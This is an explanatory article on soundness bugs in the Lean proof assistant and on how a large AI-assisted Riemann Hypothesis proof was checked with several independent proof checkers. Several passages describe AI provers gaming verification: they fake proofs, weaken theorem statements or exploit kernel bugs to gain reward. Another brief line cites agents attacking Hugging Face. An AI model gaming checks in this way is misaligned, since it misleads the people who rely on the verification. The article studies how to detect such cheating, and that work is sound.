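In September the security firm Trail of Bits announced, as a joke, a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's editor displayed its blue check marks next to the proof. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that it found the underlying bug while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of reviewing code.

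The bug was outside the proof kernel. Lean has two descriptions of many basic operations: a logical definition, which the kernel uses, and fast compiled code, which should give the same results. The results differed for one operation that cuts a piece out of a text. When the requested piece was at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. A proof that used both could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and that contradiction implies both Fermat's theorem and its negation.

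The proof needed `native_decide` to run the compiled code, so the command that prints a theorem's axioms listed one more than Lean's three standard axioms. Anyone who allowed only those three would have rejected the proof. The bug was a checker failure for users who accept compiled code, but it was harmless to others unless they trusted the blue check marks.

The bug was in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Its developers proposed a fix for the memory problem about 90 minutes after the report and merged it about three hours after the report. Resolving the disagreement between the two descriptions took five days.

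### More checkers or a smaller proof kernel

Nobody in these discussions claims that proof kernels are free of bugs. They disagree about how to live with that.

De Moura's answer is to check important proofs with several programs written by different people. Slides that Lean published in June, before the bugs, list the available proof kernels and argue that a disagreement between them exposes a bug. The postmortem concludes that the method still works, since the Collatz disproof needed a different bug in each of two programs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. The FRO also promised to invest in more independent checkers and more testing.

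Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes a version of this argument, explaining that a bug in one version of the proof kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This is true, but the Collatz disproof did not need the same bug in both programs. The official proof kernel ignored one expression, so the disproof could put whatever would make the other checker accept it there.

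Let *p* be the chance that a checker has an exploitable bug at a given moment. Assume that the checkers' bugs are independent and that an attacker can find them all and combine them in one proof. The chance that *k* checkers all fail is then *p*^*k*. If *p* is 20%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance is 20% for one checker, 4% for two and 0.8% for three. But if the third checker is a port of the first and shares its bugs, the chance stays at 4%. Lean4lean was such a port for inductive types.

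Using several checkers protects much better against honest mistakes than against attacks. A mathematician's error would go undetected only if the same proof happened to trigger a bug in every checker. The calculation for an attacker assumes the worst case, including that any two bugs can be combined. Often they can't be, because an expression that exploits a bug in one checker makes another reject the proof.

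Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the trouble starts earlier, with how much work Lean's proof kernel does. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic that starts from the Collatz case, he concedes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that a monstrous new one might turn up tomorrow. But Isabelle and its relatives, such as HOL Light, rest on much simpler rules than Lean. HOL Light's proof kernel is about 500 lines long and has no built-in treatment of inductive types or recursive functions. Other code constructs them from simpler ingredients, and the kernel checks each step.

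The Collatz bug illustrates the benefit of this arrangement. If the code for nested types lacked a check but was outside the proof kernel, the kernel would reject a step in the justification of the invalid construction. The user would get an error message instead of a false theorem, and the mistake could not make the system unsound.

Isabelle also handles finished proofs differently. It follows the LCF architecture, named after an early proof assistant, in which theorems are a protected kind of data that only the functions in the proof kernel can create, so the system does not have to keep a record of the proof. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) complained that people who prefer stored proofs treat the lack of them as a moral failing, even though Coq's users need many tricks to keep their stored proofs small. He added that his computer needs its 32 GB of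 memory to run six proof engines alongside Isabelle, not to store proofs.

Lean's choice has practical advantages. Lean and Rocq are also programming languages, and their proof kernels can run recursive functions, so a proof can include a long calculation without spelling out every step. In HOL Light, code outside the kernel has to carry out such a calculation as a long series of small logical steps. Storing the proof also makes de Moura's solution possible, because it gives a second program something to check. Isabelle's users rely more on one small kernel and on the programming language that protects it.

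If the danger is a complicated rule that somebody implemented wrongly, Paulson's solution is better because it removes the rule from the trusted code. Extra checkers have to implement the same rule again, and programmers are tempted to copy the existing code, as happened with lean4lean. If the danger is an unforeseen mistake in a simple program, adding a second program helps more than removing another 1,000 lines from the first.

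The two ideas can be combined. Breitner has begun a project that translates Lean's inductive types into simpler constructions, so that a proof kernel for a simpler theory could check the result. Lean would keep its convenient definitions, but the simpler kernel would check the constructions behind inductive types, which caused most of the trouble. Errors in the translation could change the theorem's meaning, which is a new risk, but the kernel's check of the proof would not rely on the translation being correct.

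De Moura was relaxed about possible bugs in Lean in an October interview for Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. Asked about OpenAI's Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, he said it was reasonable to ask whether Lean has bugs. He added that community members had checked the hundreds of thousands of lines with checkers they had written themselves, and that the proof passed. The article also reports that mathematicians were still arguing over whether the proof answers the original question. More checkers can't help with that, because they all check the same formal statement.

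### A bet on expert review

Even if every checker accepts a false proof, a person might notice that something is wrong. A formal methods researcher with a background in cybersecurity has bet $256 on how well people catch such errors. The other party to the bet writes Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematical library.

The security researcher wins if a flawed, AI-generated Lean proof appears within a year of the bet and meets four conditions:

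- It passes Comparator.
- It claims a result significant enough for discussion on the Lean community's forum.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time on it.
- They need at least 48 hours to discover the flaw.

The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement, so a win for the security researcher would not necessarily mean that another proof kernel had failed. Because experts have often missed errors in formal statements, if the researcher wins, the flaw is at least as likely to be a misformalization as a soundness bug.

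The security researcher argues mainly from incentives. Proofs that a program can check are ideal for reinforcement learning, the field is attracting money, and reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He expects the models' abilities to grow faster than reviewers' ability to notice the cheating. He also cites the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a reason not to assume that a model under training will behave.

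The Lean programmer agrees with much of this. He expects more soundness bugs and thinks AI systems will exploit some of them. He doubts that the result would fool experts for long, because the proof kernel may accept such tricks but they tend to look odd when examined any other way. If the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof is written out as ordinary source text, Lean reports an error before the proof kernel checks it. Lean's editor also fails when someone tries to inspect the definition interactively. Reviewers could automate the first test and run it on every definition in a proof.

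He also argues that hostile metaprograms have to use certain commands, which a text search can find. With Comparator, reviewers can study a suspicious proof in the exported file without running any of the code that came with it.

These are good reasons to expect that experts would understand an exploit once they looked at the right definition, but weaker reasons to expect that they would look there within two days. The Lean programmer admits that he worries about a small exploit inside a huge proof, because language models can easily produce 100 million lines. The automatic test helps most with proofs this large, but it would have to produce few false alarms. If one definition in 1,000 failed the test for a harmless reason, a proof with 100,000 definitions would leave about 100 for people to inspect.

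The Collatz disproof gives little guidance. Gopinathan's report came three days after its publication, which is more than 48 hours, but that includes the time it took to isolate the bug. According to the security researcher, anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating. A sudden refutation of a famous conjecture that nearly everybody believes also invites suspicion that a false proof of a plausible lemma in a long paper would not.

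### Instructed search and rewarded search

All these discoveries show that current AI systems can help find soundness bugs. They provide much less evidence about whether a prover would find one in training, where its developers reward it for accepted proofs and nobody mentions bugs.

So far, nobody has publicly documented a soundness bug that a system found only because it was rewarded for proofs. Stérin told Claude to look for proofs of False, and Trail of Bits was trying out a method of code review. The release notes credit Hulin with discovering the first July bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that Hulin was looking for one. Kumar's case could be an exception on one of the two accounts, but even then the model was working for a user, not in a training run. DeepSeek's prover did learn from reward to get false proofs accepted, but its `apply?` trick bypassed the proof kernel.

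It is least clear how OpenAI found the bugs it reported. The security researcher in the bet notes that some could have been found when a model cheated in training, rather than in a deliberate review. Neither OpenAI nor the Lean project has said how each one was found. If one did come from training, it would be the first known case of reward leading a system to a flaw in the proof kernel.

De Moura has remarked that AI companies' systems sometimes try to cheat. He is well placed to know, since the companies use Lean heavily and report problems to its developers. But cheating can include adding an axiom, changing the theorem statement or hiding a gap in the proof, all of which a good harness catches. Without a description of a particular case, his remark is evidence only that provers look for ways around the task, not that any of them found a bug in the proof kernel.

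Such finds should be rare in training. An ordinary proof could not trigger the Collatz bug. A prover would have to write a metaprogram, send a definition directly to the proof kernel, use a nested type with a phantom parameter and put an ill-typed argument in that parameter's place. A proof with only some of these steps fails and gets no reward, so training cannot build up the trick gradually. Suppose one output in 10,000 sends a definition directly to the proof kernel, and one in 100,000 of those also has the rest. Then only one output in a billion would have every step, which is too rare for most training runs to produce even once, and the `sorry` tricks and weak statements would have been rewarded long before.

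A system instructed to find bugs can instead read the proof kernel's source code, notice that a check is missing and write a short test for it. It can use each step of its reasoning to decide what to try next, so it doesn't have to find the whole combination by chance. This is probably why a few days of directed work can expose a bug that went unnoticed through years of ordinary use.

The calculation treats the outputs of a prover in training as blind guesses, but the prover may also be able to read and reason. A model that works for hours on one problem, with access to Lean's source code and permission to run its own programs, could look for a bug in the proof kernel if that seemed easier than proving the theorem. Its chance of finding one would then be closer to that of Stérin's Claude than to one in a billion. The incentive to do this is greatest on problems that the model can't solve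 honestly, and developers increasingly want to train on such problems.

The pressure is also spreading to software verification. Metz's *Cyber Defence* describes startups and larger laboratories that want to remove bugs from the world's software using AI systems that write Lean and are trained by reinforcement learning. Proofs about software tend to define many new data types, so provers will write more inductive types than they do for competition problems. This will make more use of the part of the proof kernel that has needed the most repairs, though it would not by itself have exposed the Collatz bug as long as the front end checks those definitions.

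Developers could measure the risk directly by rechecking a sample of the proofs that earned a reward with current versions of several independent checkers. If two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug, and developers could tell from the training log whether the system had stumbled on it once or had begun to use it. If they relied on the official proof kernel alone, they would record the same proof as a success.

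## How the 2026 Riemann Hypothesis proof was checked

The Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their average spacing. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with help from the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library, but no ordinary proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that the library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 modules, Lean's name for source files. A person reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than eight years to read it all.

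Alpöge has admitted that he does not fully understand some of the mathematics in the proof. He later added that the Lean code plainly contains a lot of junk but still compiles, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof one day after its release. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares this with the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on the 1998 proof and were 99% certain it was correct. Its author then ran a project from 2003 to 2014 to check it by computer.

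Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean":

1. Is the statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

The communities' joint statement covers much the same points. The first question is about the specification, the second and third are about the harness, and the fourth is mainly about the checker.

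### The statement

Mathlib already had a definition of the hypothesis. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The hypothesis leaves out the zeros at the negative even numbers because they are well understood. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Mathlib assigns it a default value there of about −0.98. Since this is not zero, the condition *s* ≠ 1 is only a precaution. The division 1/2 is between real numbers, so it doesn't round down to 0 as it did in one of the flawed benchmark problems.

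The definition of `riemannZeta` is the harder part. Textbooks usually start from the sum

1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …

which converges only if the real part of *s* is greater than 1. Mathlib's infinite sums have the value 0 when they don't converge. If Mathlib had defined the zeta function by this sum alone, the function would be zero at every *s* with a real part of 1 or less, and the formal hypothesis would be false. Mathlib therefore uses the extension of the function to the rest of the complex plane, as mathematicians do.

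*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes this part of Mathlib, which includes the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and a proof of Dirichlet's theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions. That proof uses Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to the zeta function, and would have been hard to complete with wrong definitions. The specification had therefore been tested in use, unlike most of the benchmark statements that turned out to be flawed.

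Their paper appeared in March 2025, 20 months before Alpöge's proof. Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the definition. This matters because an author who writes both the statement and the proof can change the statement, deliberately or not, until the proof works. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem uses Mathlib's definition, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

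Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who published a log of his checks, also used the proof to derive other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. An inequality found by Jeffrey Lagarias illustrates what such a derivation adds. Write σ(*n*) for the sum of the divisors of *n*, and *H* for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. The Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly if

σ(*n*) ≤ *H* + *e*^*H* · ln *H*

for every positive whole number *n*. For *n* = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side about 28.32. The inequality mentions neither complex numbers nor the zeta function, so a reader can understand it without trusting Mathlib's definition of either. If a mistake had made the formal hypothesis too weak, somebody trying to derive such an inequality from it would probably get stuck.

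The library has five main theorems, some of which go beyond the original hypothesis to cover the Dirichlet L-functions for all moduli and characters, the two settings that distinguish these functions. News reports often call this the "generalised Riemann Hypothesis", a name that mathematicians also use for broader claims. HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界*, for example, mentions consequences for algorithms for algebraic number fields. Many of those algorithms need the hypothesis for a wider class of functions, which the verified theorems don't include. A reader who relies on the theorem's name will think that it covers more than it does, though this is not a fault in the proof.

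### Getting the proof out of Lean

Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules of Alpöge's library without an error, which shows that the library is complete and that Lean's front end accepts it. But compiling the library also runs any metaprograms in it, and these can bypass the proof kernel. The people checking the library therefore had to separate the proof from the code that produced it.

They did this with an export file, which a program called lean4export writes after compilation. The file contains the definitions, statements and proof terms as plain data. A proof checker can read it without running any of the author's code, which is why the joint statement calls it inert.

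An export file can still contain claims that a checker has to test. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* emphasises that kiota, a newer checker, recalculates certain properties of inductive types that the file also lists. A checker that copied these entries would depend on the program that wrote them.

Sutherland's log also records a rebuild on a machine without a network connection. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that all of the more than 61.5 billion bytes in the resulting proof file matched the original. Dozens of other people built the library and got the same file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*. These rebuilds rule out a damaged download or tampering with one person's computer, but not a malicious library, since the same malicious code would usually produce the same bad file everywhere.

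All five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms:

- Two propositions are equal if each implies the other.
- One can choose an element from any type that has one.
- When related objects are grouped into classes, related objects belong to the same class.

This rules out `sorry`, added axioms and trusted compiled code, but not an error in the proof kernel.

### How Comparator works

Comparator combines most of these precautions. It needs a reference file that states the intended theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Someone other than the proof's author must write this file, or at least read it. For the Riemann Hypothesis the file can be very short, because it can import the definition from Mathlib.

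| Step | Failure it removes |
|---|---|
| Take the statement from the reference file | The author changes the theorem to make it easier |
| Compile the submission in a sandbox, which restricts what its code can do to the computer | The submission edits the reference file or the verdict |
| Export the reference and the submission as data | A metaprogram tampers with the memory of the program that checks the proof |
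| Compare the two statements and every definition they use | The words of the theorem stay the same but their meaning changes, or the theorem is missing |
| Compare the axioms with a fixed list | The proof assumes its conclusion, contains `sorry` or relies on compiled code |
| Check the exported proof again with Lean's proof kernel | Lean stored a theorem without checking its proof |

Comparator removes harness failures, but it does not check that the reference file is right, and it depends on the proof kernel used in the last step. Human readers therefore still have to check the specification, and additional checkers are needed to catch soundness bugs in the kernel.

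In a May 2025 discussion in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, participants considered tasks in which the submission has to supply a definition itself, such as the answer to a competition problem or a program that meets a specification. These tasks are harder to compare because a tool cannot simply require the definitions to match. Alpöge's task did not have this difficulty, since the Riemann Hypothesis leaves no definition for the submission to supply.

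### Five proof checkers

The joint statement and Sutherland's log name five proof checkers between them. The table gives the position on 22 November.

| Checker | Programming language | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own proof kernel | C++ | Accepted every module separately; a run on the complete export had not finished |
| nanoda | Rust | Accepted the complete export |
| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted every module |
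| con-leche | Lean | Accepted the complete export and matched all five theorems |
| con-ron | Rust | Among the checkers that the joint statement lists |

Nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads, or at most about 37 hours of processor time. HeadTopics reports only 3 minutes and 15 seconds for con-leche. That is hard to believe, because con-leche is slightly slower than nanoda (17 minutes against 16) in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers. HeadTopics may have meant 3 hours and 15 minutes, unless con-leche ran on much faster hardware.

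Five modules initially failed in lean4lean because they reached a limit on the number of computation steps. They passed when Sutherland raised the limit. This doesn't weaken the result, because a higher limit allows the checker to run more steps without changing the rules it applies.

Checking every module separately is slightly weaker than checking the complete export. A run on one module assumes that other runs have checked the theorems it imports. Together the runs cover the whole proof if no file changed between them. A single run on the complete export doesn't depend on that condition.

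*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) and menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* report that at 16:10 UTC on 22 November, Lean's own kernel was still checking the complete export and an end-to-end check was also unfinished. The communities had thus certified the proof before Sutherland finished his log. They had good reason not to wait, since the same kernel had accepted each module and other checkers had accepted the complete file.

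### What a verified checker guarantees

The joint statement says con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) presents this as an answer to concerns about flaws in Lean's underlying logic. ENTER.CO says nanoda has such a proof too, but the joint statement, as Mint reports it, does not.

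A correctness proof of this kind protects against programming mistakes. In the Collatz case, the official kernel left out a check on one kind of definition. If con-leche had left out a necessary check, its developers could not have completed its correctness proof. Such a proof is stronger evidence than testing, which covers only the cases that somebody thought to try.

The guarantee is only that the checker never accepts an incorrect proof. A program that rejects everything would also satisfy it, so a verified checker can still reject valid proofs, which is inconvenient but safe. Con-leche accepted 144 of the 150 valid test files in the arena, while nanoda accepted 148.

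The correctness proof has the same three weak points as any other verification. Its specification, a formal description of Lean's rules, could be wrong. If only Lean's official kernel checked the proof, a bug in that kernel could undermine it. The arena reduces this risk by using con-leche itself as one of its test files. Kiota, written in Rust, accepted that file in 2.65 minutes.

The third weak point is the software around the verified part. Con-leche is written in Lean, so it depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, and the memory bug discovered under lean-zip in April was in that runtime. Con-ron is written in Rust, so it depends on the Rust compiler instead. Both also depend on the computer's hardware.

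No correctness proof can remove every doubt about the logic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. So nobody can prove in Lean, using only the standard axioms, that a checker which accepts every valid Lean proof will never accept a proof of "False". Either the correctness proof must assume something stronger, or the checker must reject some proofs that Lean allows. If Lean's logic were inconsistent, one could prove anything in it, including that a faulty checker is correct.

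Another reason to trust the logic is that mathematicians have shown on paper that Lean's rules are consistent if ordinary set theory remains consistent when one adds infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinite set. Most specialists consider this a safe assumption. In January, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026) noted that nobody had yet turned the argument for the soundness of Lean's rules into a machine-checked proof. Con-leche was not yet among the five checkers that Joachim Breitner listed in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive in February, so its correctness proof may be quite new, and few people outside the project may have studied it.

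### What agreement among checkers is worth

Agreement among five checkers is less impressive if they share weaknesses. If a shared fault makes all of them accept a false proof with probability *c*, and each has an independent chance *p* of accepting it anyway, the chance that *k* checkers all accept it rises from *p*^*k* to

*c* + (1 − *c*) · *p*^*k*.

If *c* = 0.1% and *p* = 1%, both invented for illustration, one checker accepts the false proof with a probability of 1.1%, two with 0.11% and five with 0.1%. The second checker reduces the risk by a factor of ten, but the next three barely change it, so reducing it further requires reducing *c*.

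The five programs that checked Alpöge's proof provided fewer than five independent checks. They all relied on the same formal statement, and those that read the export file also relied on lean4export. Lean4lean had copied its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel. Con-leche and con-ron are written in different languages, but they probably share a design, since they have similar names and identical scores in the arena.

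In February, the arena listed five checkers, only three of which Breitner considered complete and serious. By late November it listed more than a dozen, but some are variants of the same program. Kiota's developers point out that it is not a modified copy of nanoda. This matters when somebody reports that another checker has accepted a proof, because variants of the same program may share bugs.

The checkers' agreement is still strong evidence, because a false proof would have had to pass Lean's own kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and two other checkers with correctness proofs.

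### Remaining doubts and the Clay Institute

Mathematicians who commented on the proof were confident, but to different degrees. According to Xataka, Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong was "approximately zero". In the first days after the announcement, Shing-Tung Yau said that James Maynard, a specialist on prime numbers, put the chance that the proof was right at 98%. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet. None of these reports mentions a specific error.

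Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors either, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. He has also published a draft that explains some of the mathematics. An explanation of the whole proof would be a further check, since mathematicians could follow it without trusting Lean's definitions, kernel or files. The mathematician Abhishek Saha expects that a joint effort could reduce the argument to under 10,000 pages, or perhaps under 1,000. Specialists could divide the work of reading a proof that is still very long.

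The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not recognised the proof. Its website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but by early December the institute had moved it to a category called "Active problems". The HeadTopics headline *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* presents the move as recognition of a solution, but the article describes only the start of a review.

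The institute normally requires publication in a recognised journal, followed by at least two years for mathematicians to examine the work and come to accept it. Its board can relax the publication requirement. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC on 2 December that no decision had been made about the prize and that the rules predated the age of AI. The delay is not evidence of a flaw, because these rules would apply to any proof.

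### Why one success says little about false proofs

The case shows that the tools can handle a very large proof. It says little about how often they would catch a false one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proof has a 90% chance of being correct before anyone checks it, and that correct proofs always pass. If the checks catch 99% of false proofs, the chance of a pass is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 90.1%.

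If they catch only half of the false proofs, it is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%.

Poor checks are slightly more likely than good ones to pass a proof, so a pass is not evidence that the checks are good. A pass also justifies more confidence when the catch rate is higher. In this example, a proof that passes is 99.9% likely to be correct if the checks are good and 94.7% likely if they are poor. People who trust Alpöge's proof because it passed the checks therefore need other evidence that the checks are good.

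The specification was also less likely than most to contain an error. The hypothesis fits in one line, somebody else had written the formal version, and experts had used its definitions in other work. Most new results lack these advantages. HK01's *什麼是黎曼猜想* mentions that a few of the formal statements OpenAI published with its mathematical results in October had technical problems. Few results will also attract dozens of volunteers who rebuild the proof within a day.

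To measure how many false proofs get through, researchers would need to submit proofs they know are false. The arena does this for the checkers on a small scale, and Nanoda rejected all 97 test files that a checker should reject. These files are not a random sample of false proofs, because they contain only the kinds of faults that the test writers thought of. Rejecting every proof in a random sample of that size would still only suggest a miss rate below about 3%. A fuller test would also plant false statements and altered definitions, and give reviewers complete submissions without telling them which were bad.

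The $256 bet in *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager* provides some evidence about the whole checking process, including human review. If somebody found a flaw in Alpöge's proof before the year is up, the case would probably meet the bet's conditions, since experts have already had the proof for much longer than 48 hours. A year without such a discovery would be harder to interpret, because reviewers may have caught every false proof quickly, there may have been none to catch, or one may have passed unnoticed.
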